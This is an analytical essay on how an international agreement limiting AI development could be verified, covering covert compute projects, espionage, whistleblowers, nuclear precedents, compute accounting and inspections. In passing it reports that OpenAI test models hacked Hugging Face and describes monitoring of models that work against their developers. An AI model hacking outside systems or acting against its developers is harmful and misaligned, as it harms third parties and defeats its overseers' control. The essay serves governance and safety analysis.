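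There were already reasons to doubt such assurances. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In July Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR considered Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. He calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

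METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November it reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. It saw no convincing evidence that a major bottleneck would arise in the next year. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

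This is the best evidence so far, and it supersedes the August findings, partly because METR could see unreleased models. But it covers only one company. METR estimates that the speed-up is between 1.3 and 3 times, and the published report leaves out most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. Some of the acceleration may also have another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models, which could have raised the trend without AI doing much of the research. METR thinks that such causes may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted.

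A doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean that a hidden project would go twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had no part in the investigation, estimates the increase in labour behind the doubling. In her simple model, research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so doubling output with the same computing power takes four times the labour. After allowing for the other inputs to progress and for ideas getting harder to find, she puts the increase in labour at perhaps tenfold.

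In the same model, a covert project with as much research labour as its open competitors but a two-hundredth of their computing power would progress at about a fourteenth of their speed (√200 ≈ 14). One reader of Plan A asked why its covert project takes over ten years to do what the open projects would have done in about one, and this calculation gives a similar slowdown. If AI systems supplied the labour, the project would be slower still, since it would have fewer chips to run them on. Copied algorithms would make it faster.

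It is an open question whether AI progress would then speed up further progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the position of a hidden project. AI systems would have to take over more kinds of research task, and each chip would have to yield more research. If some tasks still needed people, those tasks would delay the rest. If each chip yielded no more research than before, automating more tasks would only divide the same chips among more tasks.

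Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) for research per chip. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. At his central estimate, each doubling of research effort would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent (2^0.07 ≈ 1.05). At the top of the interval, it would nearly triple the growth rate.

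Tadepalli's conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration don't include the number of chips. In his equations, a small stock of chips slows progress but doesn't prevent the acceleration if the returns are high enough. However, he leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it would hurt a hidden project most.

### Keeping a margin of safety

A low cap on lawful training gives monitors more time to find a hidden project. A project with 500,000 H100e would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half, but it would need 1.6 years to reach 10²⁸ FLOP. If the dangerous level is near 10²⁸, the parties have most of that time to find the project.

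But better algorithms shrink the margin over time. If the dangerous level is 1,000 times the cap, the margin lasts 6.3 years when efficiency improves threefold a year, three years at tenfold, and less than two at fiftyfold. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so the parties can't tell how much margin they have left. A low cap also does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about five times the compute their limit allows.

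Defenders of Plan A rely more on the open projects' lead in computing power. In their scenario, open research has about 100 million H100e, which could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about three days, while the larger hidden project would take 1.6 years. The gap could also widen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, four times the larger hidden project's stock.

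This lead protects the other parties only while their open projects can use it, so it helps little under a complete halt. It also helps less against a project that wants one dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the pathogen would be harmful even if the project were behind in general. If the deal collapsed, the extra computing power would speed up the race that followed, which is why Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, calls it "dry tinder".

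The parties could also tighten the limits as efficiency improves. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. But the parties would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. After two years, a government that thought efficiency had tripled each year would want to divide the cap by 9, while one that thought it had grown tenfold each year would want to divide it by 100. Even if they agreed, tenfold annual progress would mean cutting a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁰ after four years to keep the same models out of reach. A single H100 can perform that much computation in about three days, so counting large clusters would no longer reveal violations, and the deal would depend on slowing the research itself.

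An expiry date would limit how long a cheat could work before the other side was free to resume. At present efficiency, the 100,000-chip project would have completed about a quarter of its run when a two-year deal ended, while the 500,000-chip project would have finished five months before the end. Short terms therefore help when hidden stocks are small and algorithms are slow, but they fail if the project can finish before the deal is due for renewal.

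What a hidden project could achieve also depends on when the deal starts. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the planners says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI systems have taken over the coding in AI research, because a party that cheats could then use those systems in its covert project. In the planners' scenario, the deal starts a year before that point. METR's findings suggest that a real deal might start later than in the scenario.

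## What spies, intercepts and insiders add

The earlier calculations assumed that monitors have a 30 percent chance of finding a covert project in any year. Satellites alone couldn't achieve that rate if the project were spread over many small sites, so monitors would also need information from people and communications. A foreign agency can recruit someone inside the project, intercept its messages or break into its computers, and an employee can report a violation. These sources could reveal what a known data centre is computing, which research methods a company is testing, and whether a government means to keep the agreement.

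### What an insider could reveal

An engineer who schedules jobs at a declared site knows whether its chips served customers or trained a forbidden model. A hacker who copied the schedule would also know, for the dates it covered. But *Verification for International AI Governance* doubts that intelligence operations and cyberattacks could give a state reliable, continuous access to the details of all computing in a rival's data centres. It considers these methods better suited to checking whether declarations are complete.

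Human sources are most valuable for secrets that never reach an outside network. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) gives the examples of leaders' intentions and data on isolated computers. Mulligan, who served in the CIA until 2014, writes about espionage in general, not about monitoring treaties. He thinks many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that some would respond better to a recruiter who talked about safety than to one who talked about beating China. But he expects AI to make spying harder, because cameras, facial recognition and small drones could let a security service follow every suspected foreign intelligence officer around the clock.

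Whistleblowers don't need to be recruited, and many people who work on a frontier model could become one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each person independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one of 287 people would do so is 76 percent (1 − 0.995²⁸⁷). With 30 people, it would be 14 percent, and a government could lower it further by choosing those 30 for their loyalty and watching them closely.

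Baker and colleagues suggest ways to raise the odds. Employees could privately read their employer's declarations and compare them with what they knew. They could also meet foreign verifiers regularly in person, so that a government couldn't easily silence them, and receive rewards for accurate reports. The inspected state would have to cooperate with all this, and it might not do so for a project it was hiding. A project will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues mention requiring that AI systems that do engineering work be trained to report violations. A cheat could remove that training, but would need a person to do it, and that person could report it.

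### Natanz and Fordow

The best-known secret nuclear sites found through intelligence are Iran's two uranium enrichment plants. Both use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs.

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the plant began | About 2000 | Between January 2006 and June 2007 |
| American agencies had good evidence of its purpose | About the end of 2001 | Early 2009 |
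| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned of it | About mid-2002 | September 2009 |
| The public learned of it | August 2002 | 25 September 2009 |
| IAEA officials visited | 21 February 2003 | 26–27 October 2009 |

The starting date for Natanz comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2003). Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) argues that American intelligence found the site before the Iranian dissident group that usually gets credit for exposing it. The article relies on a December 2002 trade-press report by Mark Hibbs. According to Hibbs, satellite photographs and information about Iran's purchases had made analysts increasingly suspicious over the previous year, and they had given the IAEA the coordinates some weeks before the dissidents' press conference. The dissidents also wrongly described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

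The purchasing information probably helped analysts work out what the holes in the ground were for. According to the Wisconsin Project (2003), the dissidents said Iran was passing the site off as a project to stop the spread of deserts and running it through a front company. Lewis thinks Urs Tinner, a member of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, deserves part of the credit. The journalist Ron Suskind writes in a book that Tinner had worked for American intelligence since the 1990s and helped identify Khan's customers.

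After Natanz, American agencies expected a second secret plant and looked for one, officials told Fox News. They found tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom. But Iran had been digging there before it began the enrichment plant, and for years nobody could be sure what the tunnels were for. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Official Comments Qom Disclosure* reproduces official talking points, which say that new information in 2009 increased American confidence that the site was for enrichment. They don't name the source. According to the same document, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant, so there were few possible informants.

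Both discoveries came in time, before Iran had started enriching uranium at either site. Albright and Hinderstein (2003) report in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* that IAEA officials visiting Natanz saw about 160 centrifuges, with no uranium in them, in a complex designed for more than 50,000. Even so, American agencies took one to two years to identify Natanz and one and a half to three years to identify Fordow. A hidden AI project with 500,000 H100e would need 1.6 years for the training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in the earlier example. If it had to build a data centre first, monitors would have some extra time, but if it put the chips in existing buildings, a delay like the one at Fordow could easily be too long.

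Western agencies suspected that Iran would keep moving technical advances from the plant under inspection to the hidden one, according to the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. A covert AI project could similarly use algorithms developed at an inspected one. Monitors might therefore learn more by following the people who work at both kinds of site than by watching the buildings.

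### Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the next month, after four years away, and found no stockpiles. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council, using satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and the accounts of defectors. The United States and its allies invaded in March. In autumn 2004 the American-led team that searched the country reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

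Powell's sources didn't really confirm one another, though their variety made his evidence seem strong. The claim that Iraq had germ laboratories on trucks depended mainly on an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. American officers had almost no direct access to him, and he later admitted making the story up. Another defector seemed to support him. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already warned that this second man was a fabricator, but Powell used his account.

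Expectations also affected how analysts read ambiguous evidence. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and didn't want to repeat the mistake. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, the CIA thought they were for centrifuges. Energy Department specialists correctly thought the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. A large secret purchase of AI chips would be at least as ambiguous.

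### Adding the channels together

Combining sources can make detection much more likely. Suppose spies, intercepts and whistleblowers would each detect 40 percent of covert projects. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss a project is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so together they detect about 78 percent. Under the deterrence formula, that detection rate deters a state whose gain from cheating is up to about 3.6 times the penalty.

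Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a quarter of projects are so secretive that none of the three channels can detect them, perhaps because a small, loyal team works on a military base and never discusses the project by phone. Each channel could still detect 40 percent of all projects if it caught 53 percent of the rest, but the three together would detect only 67 percent. If half of all projects were undetectable and each channel caught 80 percent of the rest, the three together would detect about 50 percent. A cheat would try to keep its project hidden from all three channels.

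Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent". That seems fair for devices on chips and interviews with staff, but less so for the three layers based on personnel, because a small, well-vetted team would weaken whistleblower programmes, interviews and the recruitment of spies at once.

Deception can deprive a state of an independent source of evidence. If a government finds out which of its officials is a spy, it can give him false information and send messages that seem to confirm it. Mulligan describes a government using AI to produce ten fake phone calls for every real one, so that listeners would need a human source to tell them which calls were genuine. The intercepts might still be useful, but they would no longer be an independent check on that source. Mulligan also warns that AI can help a would-be informant invent a convincing career, documents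 and a steady supply of secrets, so a fabricator like Curveball might be harder to expose.

More channels also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state, the chance that at least one of three does so is 14 percent. A government could cut this to 0.7 percent by acting only when at least two channels indicate a violation. But the same rule cuts detection from 78 to 35 percent, which would deter a state only if its gain from cheating were less than about half the penalty. After Iraq, it is hard to argue that governments should accept a single source, so 78 percent probably overstates the share of violations they would act on.

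### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists would use intelligence to support threats instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a great power would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was about to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would spy on each other's projects and, if necessary, escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance.

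MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. It therefore depends on knowing how close the rival is to succeeding. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter fully automated AI research, which is also among the hardest activities to recognise from outside.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He has four reasons for doubting that states could observe enough:

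- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, which may depend more on new algorithms or better use of data.
- A breakthrough could come faster than an agency could detect it and a government could respond.
- Development takes place in many laboratories and at many sites, so agencies would have to spread their efforts thinly.
- The spying needed to follow a rival's progress could also be used to steal its methods, so each side would have reason to resist it.

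A state could thus attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In Arnold's example of the first error, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud service. His example of the second is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. That surprise suggests poor analysis more than successful concealment, because a month earlier DeepSeek had published a description of V3, the model it built R1 on. Still, if agencies could overlook DeepSeek after it published its methods, they might well miss a company that kept its methods secret.

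Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They add that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in, and that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They also want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and eventually to add inspections so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

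Their first point is correct, but it doesn't answer Arnold's worry about mistaken attacks. Intelligence good enough to justify a question may not justify a bombing. Under an agreement with inspections, a government could ask to see a suspicious building. Officials could do this at Fordow about a month after the disclosure. Without such an agreement, the government must choose between waiting and sabotage, and it needs much better evidence.

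Sabotage also requires knowing where everything is. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2003 that bombing Natanz wouldn't end Iran's programme, because Iran could fairly quickly build a small plant elsewhere that would be extremely difficult to find. An AI project can store copies of its model in several places, which makes this problem worse.

### Evidence that governments can't show

A government that learns of a violation from a spy often can't say how it knows, which can make the violation hard to prove. The dispute over Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is an example. Iran had agreed to tell the IAEA as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility, but it withdrew from that commitment in March 2007. It said that construction of the plant began later that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. American officials said that construction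 began before the withdrawal, but they refused to give specific evidence, as Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) pointed out. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* used commercial satellite photographs to place the start between January 2006 and June 2007, but this didn't settle the matter because the withdrawal fell within that period.

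Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The United States and its allies watched the Fordow site for several years and planned to reveal it early in any talks with Iran. But Iran found out that they knew and told the IAEA first, according to American officials quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. By staying silent, an agency can keep learning from its source without risking his arrest or worse. But a few extra months of watching might let a covert AI project finish.

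Other countries would also have to decide whether to believe the accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without strong intelligence agencies could rely on the United States and China to check each other. But each has reasons to accuse the other falsely, and many governments remember Powell's speech. Photographs of a building or gaps in chip records would be easier to share than an anonymous engineer's testimony.

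An agreement could protect satellites from interference, as the 1972 agreements did, but no government is likely to promise not to arrest spies, and none will want to leave its AI companies open to hackers. Arnold thinks spying has been easier for China so far, because American laboratories have been careless about security and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens more closely. If American companies improve their security, China will find it harder to steal a model for a covert project, but also harder to check whether the United States is keeping its side of a deal.

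Hendrycks and Khoja recommend against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it as preparation for a bid for dominance. This is hard for companies that also have to keep out criminals and terrorists. If the companies do become secure, threats of sabotage become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, once hacking and covert sabotage stop working, MAIM would rest on the threat of missile strikes. Under a treaty, the parties could instead give inspectors the access that hackers had lost.

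## Which AI limits need access to the data centre

The access inspectors would need depends on what an agreement limits. Satellites could provide most of the monitoring needed to check a ban on large new data centres, but almost none of the monitoring needed to check a ban on automated research. The table lists the least monitoring that could plausibly check each of five limits.

| What the deal limits | Least monitoring that could check it | Main gap |
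|---|---|---|
| Large new data centres | Satellite images and power data | Small or disguised sites |
| Total number of chips | Declarations, factory and sales records, counts at declared sites | Chips missing from the records at the start |
| Size of training runs | Usage logs, with tests of their accuracy | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Automated AI research | Checks inside companies on which models do research, and how | No agreed measure of research |
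| Safety of models | Access to the model, its training records and the staff | Immature tests |

The cap on chips is the first limit for which outside monitoring isn't enough. Company accounts and customs data can be used to estimate a country's total, but for China at the end of 2025 the estimate ranged from about 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e. To check a cap more closely, a party would have to declare its chips and let inspectors count them. This isn't very intrusive, since inspectors can count chips without learning what they compute. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, adds that inspectors could examine the chips for tampering on the same visit.

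### Checking the size of training runs

A verifier can't follow every calculation in a large data centre, so the usual proposal is to account for the total chip-hours, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests whether the register is accurate. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

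How complete the register must be depends on the limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100e has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, it could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier has to account for about 68 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a violation. If the limit is 10²⁴, as in MIRI's draft agreement, the figure is 99.7 percent. A loose limit can therefore survive a lot of sloppy bookkeeping, while a strict one needs nearly perfect records. (A developer could also spread a run over several sites, so verifiers would have to add up the gaps.)

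To test the register, the verifier picks entries at random and repeats the work on computers that both sides trust. If an operator had falsified 2 percent of the register and the verifier checked 200 entries, the chance of missing every false one would be about 2 percent (0.98²⁰⁰). This assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false entry. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so verifiers have to allow for some mismatch.

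Operators won't want to show a rival their code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes how cryptographic commitments can reduce this problem. A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but if the operator later produces the data, the verifier can confirm that it matches the commitment.

1. Equipment in the operator's data centre produces commitments to the code, the model and the data that the chips use.
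2. The operator later loads the real files into a neutral data centre, which the two sides have built and guard together.
3. Software that both sides have approved compares the files with the commitments and tests whether the work broke a rule.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

A cruder method limits how fast data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Answers to users are mostly text, which takes up little space, but the 200-gigabyte training update in the earlier example would take about 23 days to send at 100 kilobytes a second. Verifiers could enforce such a limit without seeing any code.

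But developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that inference makes up a large part of RL, so RL needs much less communication than older kinds of training. Rules that rely on distinguishing training from inference become harder to check as developers use more RL.

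### Automated research and model safety

Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests an indirect check on automated research. A verifier could confirm that the model doing a company's internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. The parties would then be limiting the model, which is easier to identify than the research. This wouldn't limit how much research an approved model did, and the same model might also be writing code for ordinary products. To limit the amount of research, inspectors would have to examine the work itself, as they would in Choussat and Khoja's scheme. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in problems that such hardware can solve.

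Checking that a model is safe requires the deepest access. The best current example is a domestic arrangement described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November 2026. Depending on what they need, the assessors can examine models at different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the researchers. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that did so.

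A rival government would probably not accept these terms. OpenAI chose the assessors, and it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It can't ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI would be much more careful with Chinese inspectors than it is with assessors it chose.

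Even with full access, evaluators might not be able to tell whether a model is safe. MIRI says that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### OpenAI's pause as a test case

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its RL training for two weeks. One reason was the July incident in which its test models hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause narrower than the word implies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it applied to RL training "on our latest models intended for deployment". The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini's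 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

OpenAI's pause covered training but not inference, and tbreak reported that the company's service in the United Arab Emirates was still running. OpenAI didn't promise the pause to another government or invite anyone to verify it. If foreign analysts had tried to check it from outside while the data centres kept serving users, satellite images would have shown the same buildings with the same fans turning, and customers would have noticed no change.

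Electricity readings might have helped a little. Suppose, for illustration, that the paused work had used 15 percent of a site's chips. If OpenAI had left those chips idle, the site's power use would have fallen by somewhat less than 15 percent, and an analyst with meter readings could have noticed. If it had given the chips to customers or used them for safety tests, power use would hardly have changed. Estimates of power use from photographs are often off by a third, so they couldn't have shown a change this small.

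The analysts also wouldn't have known which weeks to examine. OpenAI announced the pause after it was over, and TechSpot pointed out that the company never said when the slowdown had started. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause had covered "certain frontier training" after the Hugging Face incident. It added that the large RL run had restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, and that some small experimental runs were still on hold. This may well be true, but the dates and the scope of the pause all come from OpenAI.

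An inspector inside the data centre could have checked much more, but would have needed job records showing where the RL attempts went and whether anyone used them to change a model's weights. Examining the chips alone would not have been enough, because a chip making RL attempts does the same kind of work as one answering a customer. Even the job records would not have shown which models OpenAI "intended for deployment", because that depends on the company's plans. A promise to stop changing the weights of every model above a certain size would have been far easier to verify.

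OpenAI probably holds much of the information that such an inspector would want. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment the model produces) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company requires the system for all tool-using RL training of its more capable models. To know what its own runs are doing, OpenAI accepts an overhead that it estimates at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing power being monitored. The system is designed to detect misbehaving models, so it would need substantial redesign before OpenAI could use it to prove anything to a suspicious government.

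Without such records, an outsider's best source would have been the staff, many of whom must have known whether the runs had stopped. Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across laboratories and countries. The pause is good evidence that those tools would have to add a lot.

### What access gives away

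An honest state also has reasons to refuse inspectors. It must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but a rival may learn its weaknesses from the same information. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff helps explain why arms control is so rare. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) gives the example of an inspector who comes to a naval base to look at one battleship and sees other things on the way in and out. Careful rules can limit that kind of leak, but others are unavoidable. If an agreement requires a list of military bases, for example, the other side can use the list to choose targets in a war.

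Satellites largely avoid this trade-off, since the rival takes its pictures anyway. Vaynman concludes that better unilateral monitoring makes agreements more likely, because states can then limit more things without letting anyone in. This strongly supports partial verification, but only for what outsiders can observe. Vaynman also says that states need more transparency when one violation would greatly alter the balance of power, as a secret nuclear weapon might. A hidden AI project could have the same effect if a lead in AI proved decisive.

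How much an inspector might learn also depends on the technology. In Daley's summary, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider how easily observers can tell permitted from forbidden uses, as in the fermenter example, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. An inspector in a biotechnology plant may see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Similarly, a data centre's chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks one job could learn about the others.

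Daley goes further and argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. Let *n* be the least information the verifying state needs, and *t* the most the inspected state will give up. A deal is possible only if *n* is no larger than *t*. Better analysis lowers *n* because the verifier can learn more about compliance from the same records, but it also lowers *t* because those records reveal more about everything else. For example, regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computers are.

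On an arbitrary scale, suppose the verifier needs 60 units of information and the inspected state will tolerate revealing up to 80. If better analysis cuts the need to 50 but the tolerance to 40, the deal is no longer possible. The inspected state also has to consider that its rival could keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI. Domestic opponents who demand more certainty would raise the verifier's need again.

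This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has observed it in AI, because no two states have negotiated access to each other's data centres. The argument also doesn't establish that *t* would fall faster than *n*. Daley's remedy, which is meant to raise *t*, is to give monitoring channels what he calls filterability. Such channels would report whether a state is complying, hold back everything else, and let the inspected state check what the verifier collected and kept. The neutral data centre is one attempt at this. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but he says this research doesn't show that the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

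If Daley is right, a government that asks for little access is more likely to get a deal, which favours partial verification. But the 2026 debate is mostly about training and automated research, and a little access doesn't reveal much about either. A government that won't accept the drawbacks of access could still verify a limit on large buildings. It could also sign a limit on research, but it would have to rely on spies and insiders to find out whether the other side was complying.

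### Measures between satellites and inspectors

States could improve outside monitoring by cooperating with each other's satellite surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed this for nuclear weapons, in a plan called Cooperative Technical Means. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, exchange data and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each would open silo doors when the other's satellite passed overhead, to show whether there was a missile inside. Each would also put identifying marks on mobile launchers and uncover the warheads on some missiles so that the other side could count them. Neither side could tell a real warhead from a decoy in the images, but the count would give an upper limit on the number of real ones on those missiles. The Federation accepts that some uncertainty would remain, but argues that such a deal would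 be easier to negotiate than one with inspections and would make deception increasingly costly.

Some of this could carry over to AI. A party could shut down a whole declared building for two weeks and let foreign satellites check that the fans had stopped. It could also train models and serve users in separate buildings. If OpenAI had done its RL training only in buildings that served no users, a satellite might have been able to confirm a complete stop. Separation would be expensive, since companies like to move chips between the two jobs as demand changes, and someone would still have to confirm that no training was happening elsewhere. AI has no equivalent of the open silo door, because looking inside a server doesn't show what it has computed.

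The parties would also want to protect satellite viewing, as the 1972 agreements did. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database of 99 compliance measures in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means (a country's own monitoring tools, such as satellites) and all seven bans on concealment were in two-party treaties. A US-China agreement would therefore have plenty of precedents, but a worldwide treaty would have none in that sample. For data centres, a ban on concealment could prohibit building a roof over cooling equipment just to block the view.

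A list of declared sites and a register of chips would strengthen these measures, since any omission would be a violation. Inspectors would still need to visit suspicious sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful patron. They suggest that an unexplained change in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation.

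Such a trigger couldn't be very sensitive. With 250 declared sites, and a 1 percent chance each month that an innocent site sets it off, inspectors would make 30 needless visits a year. New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year. The visits would also need people with the right skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Judging whether a training log is genuine probably requires such an engineer, though counting chips doesn't.

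### Which checks work now

Checks on buildings, chips and people are mostly ready, while checks on computation mostly aren't.

| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellite images; power, sales and customs records | In use |
| Chip counts and cameras at declared sites | Ready once a state grants access |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Pilots in 2026 |
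| Re-running samples of declared work | Pilots in 2026; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Under two years to design and test, on a 2024 estimate |
| New security features inside chips | Several years |
| Tests of model safety | Possible, but unreliable for many properties |

In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That forecast is more credible because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and easy training across many sites. The paper favours devices outside the chips, which might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take years to spread. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished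 advanced chip without destroying it, so the United States and China would also have to trust each other's chipmakers, such as Nvidia and Huawei.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices. They expect that a determined state could get round checks on and around the chips until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation.

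By the summer of 2026 some of the equipment had reached the pilot stage. Amodo was building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200s that copies network traffic and recomputes samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team was trying to defeat those methods and publishing the results, including failures. A rack holds a few dozen such chips, and a frontier data centre can have hundreds of thousands. The forum post on slowing AI training said that no prototype its author knew of was reliable enough to slow training substantially. The author later became more hopeful that some of the methods could be ready at short notice.

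Governments could test these methods together before they negotiate limits. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the nuclear test ban treaty. He doesn't think AI can wait that long, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. An agreement that came into force in 2027 would probably have to start with large sites and chip counts, and add limits on training only after the devices had survived serious attempts to defeat them.
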